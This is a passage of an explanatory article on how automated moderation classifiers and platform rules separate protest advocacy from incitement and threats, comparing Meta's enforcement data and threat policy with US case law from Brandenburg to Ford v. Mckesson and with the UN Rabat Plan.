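# How automated classifiers separate protest advocacy from incitement to violence

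## Advocacy, incitement and threats, and why software is asked to tell them apart

Social media companies let people argue for almost any political cause but forbid them to call for violence. Content moderators, who decide which posts stay up, have to separate the two, and on large platforms software now does much of this work. The software is usually a classifier, a program that assigns content to categories such as "breaks the rule on incitement" and "does not". Companies that run AI assistants use similar programs to screen users' questions and the assistant's answers. Protest is hard for all these programs to classify because people organising a demonstration and people organising an attack use much the same vocabulary. Both can name an enemy, a place and a time, and demand that somebody be punished.

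Advocacy is speech that argues for a cause or an action. In US law it includes arguing in the abstract that force is justified, so a pamphlet in favour of revolution counts as advocacy. Incitement is speech meant and likely to move others to commit a harmful or unlawful act. In US law, a true threat is a serious expression of intent to commit unlawful violence against a person or group, and it usually announces the speaker's own violence rather than urging others to act. A rhetorical threat uses violent language to express anger or contempt, and the speaker does not mean it literally. These are plain definitions, but courts and UN bodies have exact tests for where punishable speech begins.

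Whether the sentence "We should burn the ministry down" is advocacy, incitement or a threat depends on its purpose, audience and occasion. In an essay on whether a people under tyranny may use force, it is advocacy. If someone shouts it to a crowd standing at the ministry's door with petrol, it is incitement. If someone mails it to the minister's home with a date attached, it is a threat. A man who types it after the ministry loses his passport application for the third time is just expressing anger. A program that receives only the text doesn't have the context that distinguishes these cases.

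*The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content*, a review of software that detects hate speech and bullying, traces the problem to the rules, because most platform policies and legal definitions depend on a person's state of mind, which software cannot reliably infer from a short text. The review's example is ToxicBERT, a classifier from 2020, which labels "I'm going to kill you if you leave the dishes for me again" as threatening. A current language model would be unlikely to make that mistake. But neither a model nor a human reader can learn from a post a fact that it leaves out, such as whether the crowd it addresses has petrol.

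Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says in the violence and incitement section of its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* that people commonly express disdain by threatening or calling for violence "in non-serious ways". The company promises to remove language that incites or facilitates serious violence, and to consider context when distinguishing casual remarks from credible threats.

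### Four example posts

Four invented posts show how the categories pull apart from the wording.

- Post A: "March on the ministry, Saturday at noon. Bring banners."
- Post B: "Death to the president!", as a crowd chants it.
- Post C: "They will pay for this", about the police.
- Post D: "Meet at the Harbour Street hostel tonight. We're going to burn it."

Post A is advocacy and calls people to a lawful gathering. Post B has the most violent wording of the four, but in most settings it is a rhetorical threat, a slogan that expresses hatred of a ruler without any plan to kill him. Post D is incitement under almost any definition, since it names a target, sets a time and asks others to join in a crime.

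Post C may refer to a lawsuit, an election or an ambush. If it refers to an ambush, it is a veiled threat, which a reader can recognise only from context. That context may be in an earlier post, a photograph or last night's news.

Simple rules fail on these four examples. A filter for words about killing flags the chant but misses the plan to burn the hostel. A filter for messages that give a place, a time and an instruction to turn up flags both the arson plan and the march. To sort all four correctly, a program has to weigh what the gathering is for, who is speaking and whether anyone is likely to act.

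### From upload to appeal

People could not do this sorting by hand. TikTok users published more than 42.2 billion videos between April and June 2026, according to company figures in allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). That is roughly 460 million a day. A reviewer who spent thirty seconds on each video and worked eight hours would get through 960, so watching everything would take nearly half a million reviewers every day. TikTok removed about 188.3 million of the videos, or 0.4%, and attributes 97.4% of those removals to automation, its highest share so far. The removals cover all of TikTok's rules, including those on nudity and fraud, and incitement accounts for a small part of them.

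Meta faces a similar load. Its users post billions of items a day, and according to Meta's *How technology detects violations* (2023), its thousands of reviewers cannot check them all by themselves.

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which EU law requires, describes what happens to a post after upload. Software first compares the post with material Meta has already judged to break its rules, and typically removes exact or near-exact copies. This works well for recirculated images but can't catch a newly written sentence. For new material, Meta relies on AI models that estimate how likely a post is to violate a given policy.

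The estimate and the decision come from different systems. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), one model predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and separate enforcement software then determines whether to delete it, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to a human reviewer. Most posts stay up without any of these actions. Software also ranks the posts awaiting review by how severe the suspected violation is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely the violation is, so Post D ought to go near the front of the queue.

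Users can also report posts, but a person may not review them. Meta lets its technology decide whether to act on a reported post if it can analyse the content. When human reviewers make a decision, they record which policy they applied, and Meta uses those records to train the next version of the classifier.

A user whose post Meta removes can ask for another review. If Meta upholds its decision, the user may be able to go to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review contested cases. People in the EU can also take a dispute to a certified outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe, whose *Transparency Report* (2026) covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. TikTok says it also uses automation and human moderators together, and that people can appeal when it removes their posts.

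Automation accounts for a much smaller share of removals for incitement than for content overall. In the first half of 2025, Meta removed 23.8 million non-advertising items from Facebook in the EU, 81% of them by automation. The share was over 99% for spam, but only 11% under the Violence and Incitement policy (75,997 of 682,851 removals). Software may well have flagged many of the remaining posts for review, but presumably a person decided to remove them. This fits the difficulty of the material. Software can confidently recognise a spam link that has been posted thousands of times, but a phrase such as "they will pay for this" gives it much less evidence to use.

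The 11% may already be out of date because the division of labour is changing. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta announced that it would gradually move to "AI-first enforcement", one policy area at a time, where newer models consistently outperform its existing systems in tests. Under the plan, people will still make the most complex decisions, including final decisions on appeals over disabled accounts. Meta's EU moderation staff fell from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in its latest report, according to Social Media Today (2026).

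### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A classifier usually gives a post a score for each category, often between 0 and 1, rather than a yes or no. A higher score means that the post more closely resembles the violations in the classifier's training data. The company sets a threshold, and the system removes posts that score above it or sends them to a human reviewer.

The system makes a false positive error when it flags permitted content, such as the march in post A, as violating, and a false negative error when it lets through violating content, such as the call to burn the hostel.

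Precision is the share of flagged posts that violate the rule, and recall is the share of violating posts that the system flags. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a million posts contain 1,000 genuine calls to violence, and that a company tries the same classifier at two thresholds.

| Threshold | Posts flagged | Flagged posts that violate | False positives | False negatives | Precision | Recall |
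|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1,200 | 800 | 400 | 200 | 67% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 550 | 500 | 50 | 500 | 91% | 50% |

The stricter threshold wrongly flags 350 fewer posts but misses 300 more calls to violence. A better classifier could reduce both errors, but with a given classifier the company can only reduce one by increasing the other. Overall accuracy hides these errors because violations are so rare in the example that a program that flagged nothing would be right about 99.9% of the posts.

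Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) defines "enforcement precision" as the percentage of removals that were correct. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. By Meta's own estimate, then, roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was a mistake under its own rules. The figure is an average over every policy, so precision on political speech could be much worse or better without changing it much.

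The headline figures don't include recall, which is much harder to estimate than precision. A company can measure precision by rechecking a sample of what it removed, but to measure recall it has to know what it missed. If one post in a thousand is a violation, reviewers must read about a thousand posts to find each one. Meta instead reports prevalence, an estimate of how much of what people view breaks the rules.

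A false positive in this field keeps political speech from being heard. If a platform takes down a call for a Friday march and restores it on Monday, the organisers' appeal has succeeded too late to help the march. Meta usually decides appeals faster than that, with a median of 0.9 hours for Facebook and Instagram users in the EU in the first half of 2025. The larger problem is that most people never appeal. In that period, Facebook made 682,851 removals for Violence and Incitement, received 120,055 complaints about such removals and restored 19,443 posts. Some of the complaints concerned earlier removals, so the two totals do not match exactly. The figures do not show how many of the uncontested posts were also lawful protest.

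A small error rate can also produce many mistakes. Meta estimated that it wrongly removed fewer than one in every 1,000 items in the third quarter of 2025, but users had produced hundreds of billions of items, so the number of mistakes could still have been a hundred million or more. Software errors tend to occur together, because a fault in a shared system can affect every post that passes through it, while a tired reviewer misjudges only the posts they see. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) records that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period in late 2025.

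A false negative can lead to deaths. If the platform catches post D within minutes, fewer people may turn up at the hostel, and Meta's staff can alert the police, as the company says it does when it believes there is a genuine risk of physical harm. The people who wrote the post may go even if it is removed, but if it stays up until morning, the chance to intervene has gone.

Meta changed its balance between the two errors in January 2025. Under the slogan "More Speech and Fewer Mistakes", it switched off a significant part of the automation that had searched for harmful posts before anyone reported them, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter moderation, compared nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US Congress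 in the six months before and after the change. Violent threats quadrupled, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026), and harassment more than doubled.

That is evidence that more threats stayed visible, but it doesn't show that weaker detection caused the whole rise. Facebook users were also seeing more political content by then, so they had more occasions to abuse politicians. The Center also counted comments, and a comment calling for a murder may be a true threat or a rhetorical one.

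## What Brandenburg, the true-threats rule and the Rabat Plan require

Whether a comment calling for a politician's death is a crime depends on where its writer lives and on facts that may not appear in the comment. The First Amendment stops American governments from punishing most speech, and the US Supreme Court has interpreted it through one test for incitement and another for threats. The United States and most other countries have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty that protects speech but obliges states to ban a narrow part of it. The Rabat Plan of Action is UN-backed guidance on how serious speech has to be before a state treats it as criminal incitement to hatred.

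### The four parts of the Brandenburg test

The US rule on incitement comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). In the summer of 1964 Clarence Brandenburg, who led a Ku Klux Klan group, invited a Cincinnati television reporter to film a rally on an Ohio farm. The film shows twelve hooded figures, some of them armed, burning a cross. In another scene Brandenburg says in a short speech that if the president, Congress and the Supreme Court keep suppressing white people, "it's possible that there might have to be some revengeance taken". He then announces a march on Congress on the Fourth of July, "four hundred thousand strong", after which one group will go to Florida and another to Mississippi.

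Ohio prosecuted Brandenburg under a 1919 law that made it a crime to advocate violence or other unlawful methods as a means of political reform. The trial court fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that a state may punish advocacy of force or lawbreaking only when the speaker's words are "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and will probably bring it about.

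That rule has four parts, and the First Amendment protects the speech if any of them is missing. First, the speaker has to advocate force or a breach of the law. A call to sit down on a motorway meets this requirement because the breach need not be violent, but a call to join a lawful march doesn't. Second, the words "directed to" require the speaker to intend that force or breach to happen. A historian who argues that an old revolt was justified isn't trying to start a new one, even if a reader then does.

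The other two parts of the test require the lawless action to be imminent and likely. The Court has never defined imminence as a number of hours or days. Likelihood depends mostly on the audience. A furious crowd outside a police station may well do what a speaker demands, while shouting the same demand in an empty park is not dangerous because nobody is there to act on it.

Brandenburg's speech shows why talk of revenge, a named target and a date must relate to the same act before they suggest a plan of attack. His speech contained all three, but the date was for a march on Congress, which is lawful. The revenge he spoke of had no date, victim or method, and it depended on what the government did next. The only people at the rally were Klan members and the news crew.

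The Court reversed the conviction because the Ohio law punished advocacy as such, and because neither the indictment nor the judge's jury instructions limited the crime to incitement to imminent action. Quoting one of its earlier decisions, the Court contrasted the abstract teaching that violence is justified with "preparing a group for violent action and steeling it to such action". The opinion gives the test but does not work through the speech to show how it applies, so the details come from later cases about protesters.

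### Two protest cases

In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the US Supreme Court considered the words "We'll take the fucking street later" (or possibly "again" instead of "later"). In May 1970, 100 to 150 antiwar demonstrators had blocked a street at Indiana University, and a sheriff and his deputies were walking up it to clear them. Gregory Hess was standing off the street. As the sheriff passed, he heard Hess say the swear word and immediately arrested him.

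Indiana's courts found that Hess had intended to incite further lawless action and was likely to succeed. The Supreme Court disagreed, partly because two witnesses had testified that he did not seem to be urging the crowd back into the street or speaking to anyone in particular, so it could not say that he was advocating any action. The Court also found "later" too vague, since Hess was at best counselling "present moderation" and at worst advocating something illegal "at some indefinite future time".

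Three justices dissented. Justice William Rehnquist pointed out that Hess had spoken loudly while facing a crowd that had just defied the police, and that a listener could reasonably have taken him to mean more or less immediate action. He thought the majority simply preferred one reading of the evidence to another. The nine justices disagreed about what one short sentence meant even though they all had the same testimony about Hess's tone, his position and the direction he was facing.

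The speaker in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982) used far more violent language. In 1966 Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, voted to boycott white merchants until local leaders met their demands for racial equality. Three years later, after a young Black man was shot dead during an encounter with two police officers, the boycott's main organiser, Charles Evers, spoke to several hundred people. He told them "we're gonna break your damn neck" if any of them went into the "racist stores". The merchants sued, and a Mississippi judge held nearly all the defendants, including Evers and the civil rights organisation NAACP, liable for all the merchants' losses over seven years.

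The judge had identified ten violent incidents, and in some of them people beat boycott-breakers or fired shots at their homes. The Supreme Court accepted that those responsible could be liable for the damage they caused. It also admitted that Evers's audience might have understood him to be "inviting an unlawful form of discipline", but it held that the First Amendment protected his speech.

Most of what Evers said was a plea for unity, and the Court wrote that an advocate must be free to stir an audience with spontaneous and emotional appeals. Timing also mattered, because with one possible exception the violence in 1966 came weeks or months after Evers's speech that April, and the judge had found no violence after the 1969 speeches. The Court added that if violence had followed the threat to break necks, Evers's liability would have been a "substantial question".

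The Court listed three grounds on which a protest leader could be liable for what others did:

- The leader authorised, directed or later approved particular wrongful acts.
- The leader's speeches were likely to incite lawless action, which then followed within a reasonable period.
- The speeches were evidence that the leader had given other people specific instructions to commit or threaten violence.

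All three depend on evidence about events or instructions outside the speech. The Court ruled thirteen years after Evers spoke, when it knew that nobody's neck had been broken, but a platform that has to decide within minutes of an upload doesn't know what will follow.

### Threats need less proof of intent

The US Supreme Court has a separate rule for threats because a person can make one without wanting anyone else to act. The rule began with *Watts v. United States* (1969), decided seven weeks before Brandenburg. At a rally in Washington in August 1966, an 18-year-old named Watts told a discussion group that he would not obey his military draft notice. If the army ever made him carry a rifle, he said, "the first man I want to get in my sights" was President Lyndon Johnson. A jury convicted him of threatening the president.

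The Supreme Court ordered Watts's acquittal. It held that the law covered only a true "threat", and that Watts had engaged in "political hyperbole" because he was speaking in a political debate, he made the shooting depend on an induction that he had vowed would never happen, and his listeners laughed. A transcript of his sentence would include the condition but not his listeners' reaction.

In an opinion supporting that result, Justice William Douglas recalled that courts had upheld prosecutions for such language before, in 1917 over a remark that President Woodrow Wilson ought to be killed and in 1942 over posters urging passers-by to hang President Franklin Roosevelt. Under that older approach, the crowd chanting post B, "Death to the president!", could have been prosecuted for the wording alone.

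*Watts* left open what a speaker has to know or intend, and the US Supreme Court settled that question in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Between 2014 and 2016, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a local singer he did not know. She blocked him repeatedly, but he kept opening new accounts. According to the ABA Journal's *SCOTUS overturns 'true threats' conviction*, Colorado argued that it did not have to prove anything about his state of mind if a reasonable person would have found the messages threatening.

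The Court rejected that argument and vacated the conviction. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a purely objective standard would deter people from saying harmless things for fear of being misread and jailed, according to the Court news site SCOTUSblog. Her opinion requires proof that the speaker was reckless, but not that he meant to frighten anyone. A speaker is reckless if he is aware of a substantial risk that others will see his words as threatening violence and says them anyway. Someone who posts a photograph of an officer's front door with the caption "sleep well" may only want to look tough, but he is reckless if he knows that the officer's family will probably take it as a threat.

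Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Counterman's conviction could not stand, but thought recklessness too vague a basis for imprisoning people over heated words in a polarised country. She would have left for another case the question of what mental state threat prosecutions require in general, though she thought the answer was intent.

### Liability for someone else's violence

A lawsuit over a protest in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, has raised the question of whether an organiser can be liable without inciting or threatening anyone. On 9 July 2016 a crowd gathered outside a police station after officers killed a Black resident, Alton Sterling. Somebody threw a rock or a piece of concrete that hit Officer John Ford in the face. He lost teeth, suffered a concussion and later left the police. Nobody has identified the thrower. Ford sued DeRay Mckesson, a well-known Black Lives Matter activist who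 was there.

Both sides agree that Mckesson did not advocate violence, according to FindLaw's *Can a Protest Leader Be Sued for Negligence When Crimes Occur?*. Ford claims that Mckesson was negligent in leading the protest because he should have foreseen that taking a crowd onto a highway would lead to a violent confrontation with the police. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, first accepted that theory in 2019. The Supreme Court set the ruling aside in 2020 because it was unsure that Louisiana law allowed such a claim. Louisiana's supreme court then said that the law did allow it, and the Fifth Circuit accepted the theory again in 2023.

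A district court dismissed the case in 2024 for lack of evidence and on First Amendment grounds. On 19 March 2026 the Fifth Circuit revived it, ruling by two votes to one that a jury should hear it. Judge Edith Jones (2026), in *Ford v. McKesson*, wrote that a jury could find that Mckesson had led the protest, citing among other evidence that he had "amplified" posts about it to more than 250,000 Twitter followers. She held that *Counterman* concerned criminal threats and did not affect the case. She added that a jury could infer an intent to produce disorder when a leader sends people to block a road.

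Judge Carolyn King replied in her dissent that Jones had looked at the wrong unlawful act. Mckesson may have intended people to walk onto the highway, but Ford was suing over the rock, and nobody alleged that Mckesson wanted anyone to throw it. King quoted *Counterman*, in which the Supreme Court described incitement as often "a hair's-breadth away" from political advocacy. The Court gave that closeness as its reason for requiring intent for incitement but only recklessness for threats. In King's view, a negligence claim lets a plaintiff avoid the intent requirement.

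King also thought the evidence was weak. Ford first testified that he had heard no orders from Mckesson, then changed his account after his own lawyer prompted him. There was no proof that the thrower was a protester, so under the ruling an opponent might expose organisers to a lawsuit by turning violent at their march. King wrote that posts repeating the details of a planned protest make someone its promoter, not its organiser.

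The dissent has the better argument on intent, since a leader whom the incitement test protects could still face ruinous damages in a civil suit. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026), which represents Mckesson, asked the Supreme Court on 20 November 2026 to review the March ruling. The Court had declined an earlier request in April 2024, when Sotomayor wrote that *Counterman* should guide any further proceedings. If the ruling stands, a message like post A, "March on the ministry, Saturday at noon", would remain lawful to publish but could help make its author liable for damages when a stranger throws a rock.

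### What the UN Covenant protects and prohibits

Article 19 of the Covenant protects freedom of expression but lets states restrict it to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. Article 20(2) requires states to prohibit by law "advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred" when it amounts to "incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence". Article 21 protects peaceful assembly and permits restrictions on similar grounds.

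The duty in Article 20(2) has no American equivalent, because the First Amendment limits what a government may ban and does not require it to ban anything. When the United States ratified the Covenant in 1992, it entered a reservation that Article 20 did not require any law that would infringe free speech under the US Constitution.

Any restriction on expression, including a law against incitement, has to pass a three-part test. The *Rabat Plan of Action* (2012), from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), gives the fullest account of how the test applies to incitement laws. Experts adopted the plan in Morocco after OHCHR had held workshops on four continents.

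- Legality: a published law has to define the restriction clearly and narrowly. A ban on "posts that disturb harmony" fails, because nobody can tell in advance what it covers.
- Legitimate aim: the restriction has to protect one of the interests that the Covenant lists. Saving a minister from embarrassment isn't one of them.
- Necessity: the restriction has to answer a pressing social need by the least intrusive means available, and the benefit has to outweigh the damage to free expression. A government that blocks a whole social network to stop one post fails this part.

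The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors compliance with the Covenant, explained Article 21 in its *General comment No. 37 (2020) on the right of peaceful assembly*. The comment describes assembly as a way for people to "express themselves collectively" and help shape their societies. *HR Committee*, a statement by the free-expression campaign group ARTICLE 19, calls the comment an authoritative interpretation and notes that it is the Committee's first devoted to Article 21. The comment also covers online assemblies, according to *General Comment 37*, a guide from ICNL, a nonprofit that works on civil society law.

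General Comment 37 defines violence at a protest as only physical force that is likely to cause injury, death or serious damage to property, so shoving or blocking traffic is not enough. Isolated violence by some participants should not count against the others or the organisers. The Fifth Circuit took nearly the opposite approach in Mckesson.

### The six Rabat factors

The Rabat Plan's best-known part is a test for deciding when incitement to hatred is serious enough to be a crime. The UN-backed summary *One-pager on "incitement to hatred"* sets out six factors:

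1. Context. A court places the statement in the social and political conditions of the time when the speaker made and spread it. A slur against a minority is more dangerous in a week when mobs are attacking that minority's shops.
2. Speaker. What counts is the speaker's position in society, and particularly the speaker's standing with the audience. A bishop or an army commander can move people whom an anonymous account cannot.
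3. Intent. The speaker has to mean to stir up the audience against the group. Negligence and recklessness are not enough, and neither is merely passing the material on.
4. Content and form. A court considers how direct and provocative the words are, along with their style and the kind of argument they make.
5. Extent. This covers the size of the audience, how public the statement was, how often the speaker repeated it and by what means. It also includes whether the audience had the means to act.
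6. Likelihood, including imminence. The violence or discrimination need not actually happen, but a court has to find a "reasonable probability" that the speech would succeed in causing action against the group. The causal link should be fairly direct.

A statement has to meet all six of the Rabat Plan's criteria to be a crime. A hateful speech by a famous preacher to thousands of armed followers is not criminal under the test if the preacher did not intend to incite them. Intent is either present or absent, but context, reach and the speaker's status are matters of degree, and the Plan doesn't specify how large an audience or how tense a situation has to be. Two careful judges could therefore apply all six criteria and reach different verdicts.

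The test also covers only hatred against national, racial or religious groups. A call to overthrow a government falls outside it, however violent, unless the speaker also targets such a group. A state may still punish the call under another law, but that law must pass the three-part test.

OHCHR divides hateful speech into speech that is criminal, speech that may justify a civil suit or an administrative penalty, and speech that calls for no penalty but still raises concerns about tolerance and civility. Criminal punishment is a last resort. The Rabat Plan reports with concern that many states left real incitement unpunished while using vague incitement laws to persecute minorities.

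### The tests compared

| | US incitement (Brandenburg) | US true threat | Article 20(2) with the Rabat factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech covered | Advocacy of force or lawbreaking | Serious expression of intent to commit unlawful violence | Advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites harm |
| Possible targets | Anyone or anything | A person or group | Only a national, racial or religious group |
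| State of mind | Intent to produce lawless action | Recklessness is enough | Intent; recklessness is not enough |
| Feared result | Any lawless action, violent or not | Violence by the speaker | Discrimination, hostility or violence |
| Timing | The action has to be imminent | No imminence required | Imminence is part of judging the risk |
| Probability | The action has to be likely | None required; the speaker need not plan to act | Reasonable probability of fairly direct harm |

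Each incitement test can cover speech that the other doesn't. Suppose a radio preacher tells listeners every week for a year to drive a religious minority out of town "when the day comes". Brandenburg probably protects these words, for the same reason that it protected Hess's "later". Under Rabat, the repetition, the preacher's standing and tension in the town might together show a reasonable probability of harm, and a court could convict if it also found intent. Shouting "Smash the doors now!" to a crowd outside parliament is incitement under Brandenburg, but Rabat doesn't cover it because a parliament is not a national, racial or religious group.

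Recklessness can be enough for a true threat in the United States, but not for incitement under either test. A user who shares an inflammatory rumour about a minority, knowing that it may set off a riot but not wanting one, therefore lacks the intent that both incitement tests require. If the user instead sends a frightening message to one member of that minority, knowing how it will probably sound, the message may be a true threat under US law.

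### The four example posts under the tests

| Post | US incitement | US true threat | Article 20(2) and Rabat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "March on the ministry, Saturday at noon. Bring banners." | No | No | No |
| B: "Death to the president!", as a crowd chants it | Usually no | Usually no | No |
| C: "They will pay for this", about the police | Usually no | Depends on context | No |
| D: "Meet at the Harbour Street hostel tonight. We're going to burn it." | Probably yes | Possibly | Depends on who lives there |

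Post A does not urge anything unlawful or express hatred of anyone, so it does not meet the first requirement of any of the tests. Only a ban on the march could complicate this. The post would then advocate breaking the law, but Article 21 would limit the state's power to impose the ban.

Whether post B is incitement depends on the setting. At an ordinary demonstration, the chant names no time, plan or method and is at least as hyperbolic as Watts's statement. If the crowd has trapped the president's car and some of its members are carrying iron bars, the same four words may be incitement. Article 20(2) doesn't cover the chant in either setting, because it targets an officeholder rather than a national, racial or religious group.

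Post C isn't incitement on its face because it doesn't ask anyone to do anything. Whether it is a true threat depends on how readers would understand "pay" and on what the writer knew about how they would understand it. If the writer had sent an officer pictures of his children's school the day before, a jury might well find recklessness. The post also falls outside the Rabat Plan's subject, incitement to national, racial or religious hatred, because the police are not a national, racial or religious group.

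Post D comes closer to meeting the Brandenburg test than the other posts do. It urges a crime, and "tonight" is a definite time, unlike "later". The wording is good evidence of purpose, but a court would still need to know whether the writer was serious and whether anyone was likely to come. A teenager with no followers who was quoting a film would not have incited anyone. The residents might also treat the post as a true threat if it reached them.

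Under the Rabat Plan, the assessment of post D depends on who lives in the hostel and why the writer wants to attack it, and neither is in the text. A court can go on to the six factors if the hostel houses refugees of one nationality and the writer wants to attack them because of their nationality. If it houses backpackers and the writer has a grudge against the owner, Article 20(2) does not apply, although burning it down would be just as criminal and deadly.

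What software can do with each element depends roughly on whether the evidence is in the text. The text usually shows the content and form, and often whether a post advocates something unlawful. It may also name a group or give a time, which helps with imminence. Context, the speaker's standing, intent and likelihood depend mainly on facts outside the text. Extent does too, but a platform has better evidence of it than most courts because it counts followers, shares and views. Those counts can support a finding about reach, but they don't show whether viewers approved of the post.

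### Whether companies should use these tests

The tests bind states. The First Amendment restrains American governments, the Covenant creates duties for the countries that have ratified it, and the Rabat Plan addresses its recommendations mainly to legislatures and courts. Private platforms may delete posts that no US court could punish, and they routinely do, because their policies prohibit more than the law does. Meta's Oversight Board nevertheless uses the Rabat factors in some of its decisions.

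One reason for companies to adopt the Covenant's standards is that a platform can silence a speaker as effectively as many governments can. Most countries have accepted the Covenant as a treaty, whereas a user in Kenya or Peru has no vote on an American company's rules. The Covenant also gives a company a principled response when a government demands the removal of a protest call, because the company can ask which law, legitimate aim and pressing need justify the demand. The necessity requirement suits platforms particularly well because they often have less intrusive options than deletion, such as reducing a post's reach or attaching a warning.

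Applying the Rabat factors would also give moderators better evidence for their decisions. A moderator who has to record who is speaking, to whom and in what circumstances is less likely to remove a slogan for its wording alone. A high threshold also means fewer removals, so less political speech is removed by mistake.

The main argument against companies adopting these tests is that they decide whether the state may imprison or fine somebody, and a threshold that is right for a prison sentence may be too high for deleting a post. A company that followed Brandenburg strictly would have to host a user who praised last week's massacre and recommended another at some unspecified time. Many people would leave such a service, and keeping that user would make nobody safer. The Rabat Plan accepts lighter measures against speech that falls below the criminal threshold. A company would also need further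 rules because Rabat does not cover violence against politicians or police, and Brandenburg does not cover threats.

Procedure is another obstacle, because OHCHR presents the Rabat test as something for independent courts that give each party a fair and public hearing. Hess waited three and a half years for a final ruling on one sentence he had spoken, and after ten years no jury has heard the case against Mckesson. Facebook removes thousands of items a day for violence and incitement in the EU alone. If a company applied the six Rabat factors in a few seconds, it would be using legal terms without the evidence, witnesses or independent judge of a court, and users might trust the result more than they should.

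These objections are strongest against using the tests as a rule for automated removal, and weaker for appeals and the few disputes that a company can investigate properly. If a post must meet every Rabat factor before it is removed, software that analyzes only the post will almost never have enough evidence to remove it, because a post rarely proves intent or likelihood of harm. A company that automates the test must therefore either rely on the software's guesses about intent and likelihood or write a simpler rule that omits them.

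## What platform rules prohibit, compared with the law

Most large platforms have simpler rules than the law. Their policies depend mainly on what a post says and whom it targets, and seldom require anyone to show that violence is likely or imminent.

### How Meta defines a threat

Meta's *Violence and incitement*, the published standard for Facebook and Instagram, defines a threat as words or images representing "an intention, aspiration or call for violence against a target". That takes in several kinds of sentence, shown here with invented examples:

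- A statement of intent: "I'm going to shoot the mayor."
- A call for action: "Somebody shoot the mayor."
- Advocacy: "People ought to shoot corrupt mayors."
- An expression of hope: "I hope somebody shoots the mayor."
- A conditional statement: "If the mayor closes the hospital, he should be shot."

Under US law, the statement of intent may be a true threat, and the call for action is incitement only if it meets the Brandenburg test. The First Amendment ordinarily protects the other three, but Meta can remove all five.

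Meta's rules on threats depend on the severity of the threatened violence and on the target. Meta prohibits threats of violence that could kill (high severity) against anyone, including heads of state. It removes threats of serious injury (mid-severity) against private people and protected groups, which are defined by characteristics such as race or religion, even if the threats aren't credible. It removes such threats against politicians or the members of a political party only if they are credible. Threats of low-severity violence, presumably a slap or a shove, break the rule only when they target children, high-risk people, protected groups or private adults, who must report the threat themselves.

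Credibility is the nearest equivalent to Brandenburg's likelihood requirement, but Meta's detailed rules require it only for threats to injure public figures and unprotected groups. The policy's introduction is more lenient because it allows for casual remarks. A moderator who starts from the introduction will probably leave post B, "Death to the president!", online, but one who starts from the line on high-severity threats may well remove it.

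Meta's rules protect police officers more than the politicians who command them. Meta removes threats against law enforcement and election officials whether or not the threats are credible, although moderators need additional context to apply this rule. The policy also forbids people to admit to serious violence, but exempts violence by the police, soldiers and state security personnel. Read literally, it prohibits a demonstrator from posting "I broke that officer's arm", unless it was self-defence, but allows an officer to post "I broke that demonstrator's arm".

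### Veiled threats and weapons

Under Meta's test for veiled threats, a post must have both a threat signal and a contextual signal. It has a threat signal if it retaliates for a grievance, refers to a historical or fictional act of violence, makes a threatening call to action, or reveals sensitive knowledge such as the target's address or route to work. It has a contextual signal if local experts confirm that the statement could lead to imminent violence, the target or an authorised representative has reported the post, or the target is a child.

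Suppose someone writes post C, "They will pay for this", the morning after a police shooting. The grievance counts as the threat signal. The contextual signal may come after the post is published, since a complaint from someone authorised to act for the officers is enough. Under *Counterman*, a court would instead have to consider what the writer knew about how readers would take the words.

Meta's weapons rules apply even when a post names no victim. Meta removes threats to take up weapons, to bring them to a location or to enter a location by force. Its examples of locations include places of worship, schools, polling stations and places with temporary signs of a heightened risk of violence. If post A had read "Bring rifles" instead of "Bring banners", Meta could remove the call to march, even in an American state where people may legally carry rifles at a demonstration. A call to occupy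 the ministry might also count as a threat of forcible entry, although a sit-in can be peaceful.

Meta removes references to election-related gatherings if the post contains a signal of threatened violence. Such a signal can be a picture of a weapon or a reference to arson, theft or vandalism.

### Brandenburg's sentence under Meta's rule

At the Klan rally, Brandenburg said that there might have to be "some revengeance" if the president, Congress and the Supreme Court kept suppressing white people. The First Amendment almost certainly protects that sentence. It would fit Facebook's definition of a threat, because it is conditional and has named targets. But "revengeance" could mean anything from an assassination to an election campaign, so the outcome would depend on how a moderator interpreted the word.

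A moderator might take the word to mean killing, a natural reading with armed men standing around the speaker. The rule on high-severity threats would then apply, and Meta could remove the video without asking whether an attack was likely or imminent. If the moderator took the word to mean a beating, the threat would have to be credible, because the targets are public figures. A moderator who found the word too vague to classify could still use the checklist for veiled threats. The speaker is responding to a grievance, so a complaint from a congressman's office would satisfy the rest of the checklist.

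Watts's remark about getting President Johnson in his rifle sights fits Meta's definition even better, because Watts mentioned both a weapon and a target. The remark was conditional, which helped persuade the Supreme Court to call it hyperbole, but that does not take it outside the definition. Meta could exempt it only under the policy's general promise to consider context.

Meta might also remove Brandenburg's video without evaluating his words. Its separate *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* policy lists "I am a grand dragon of the KKK" as an example of a prohibited post. The Cincinnati station that filmed the rally could probably still post the footage as news reporting.

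### The word "antifa"

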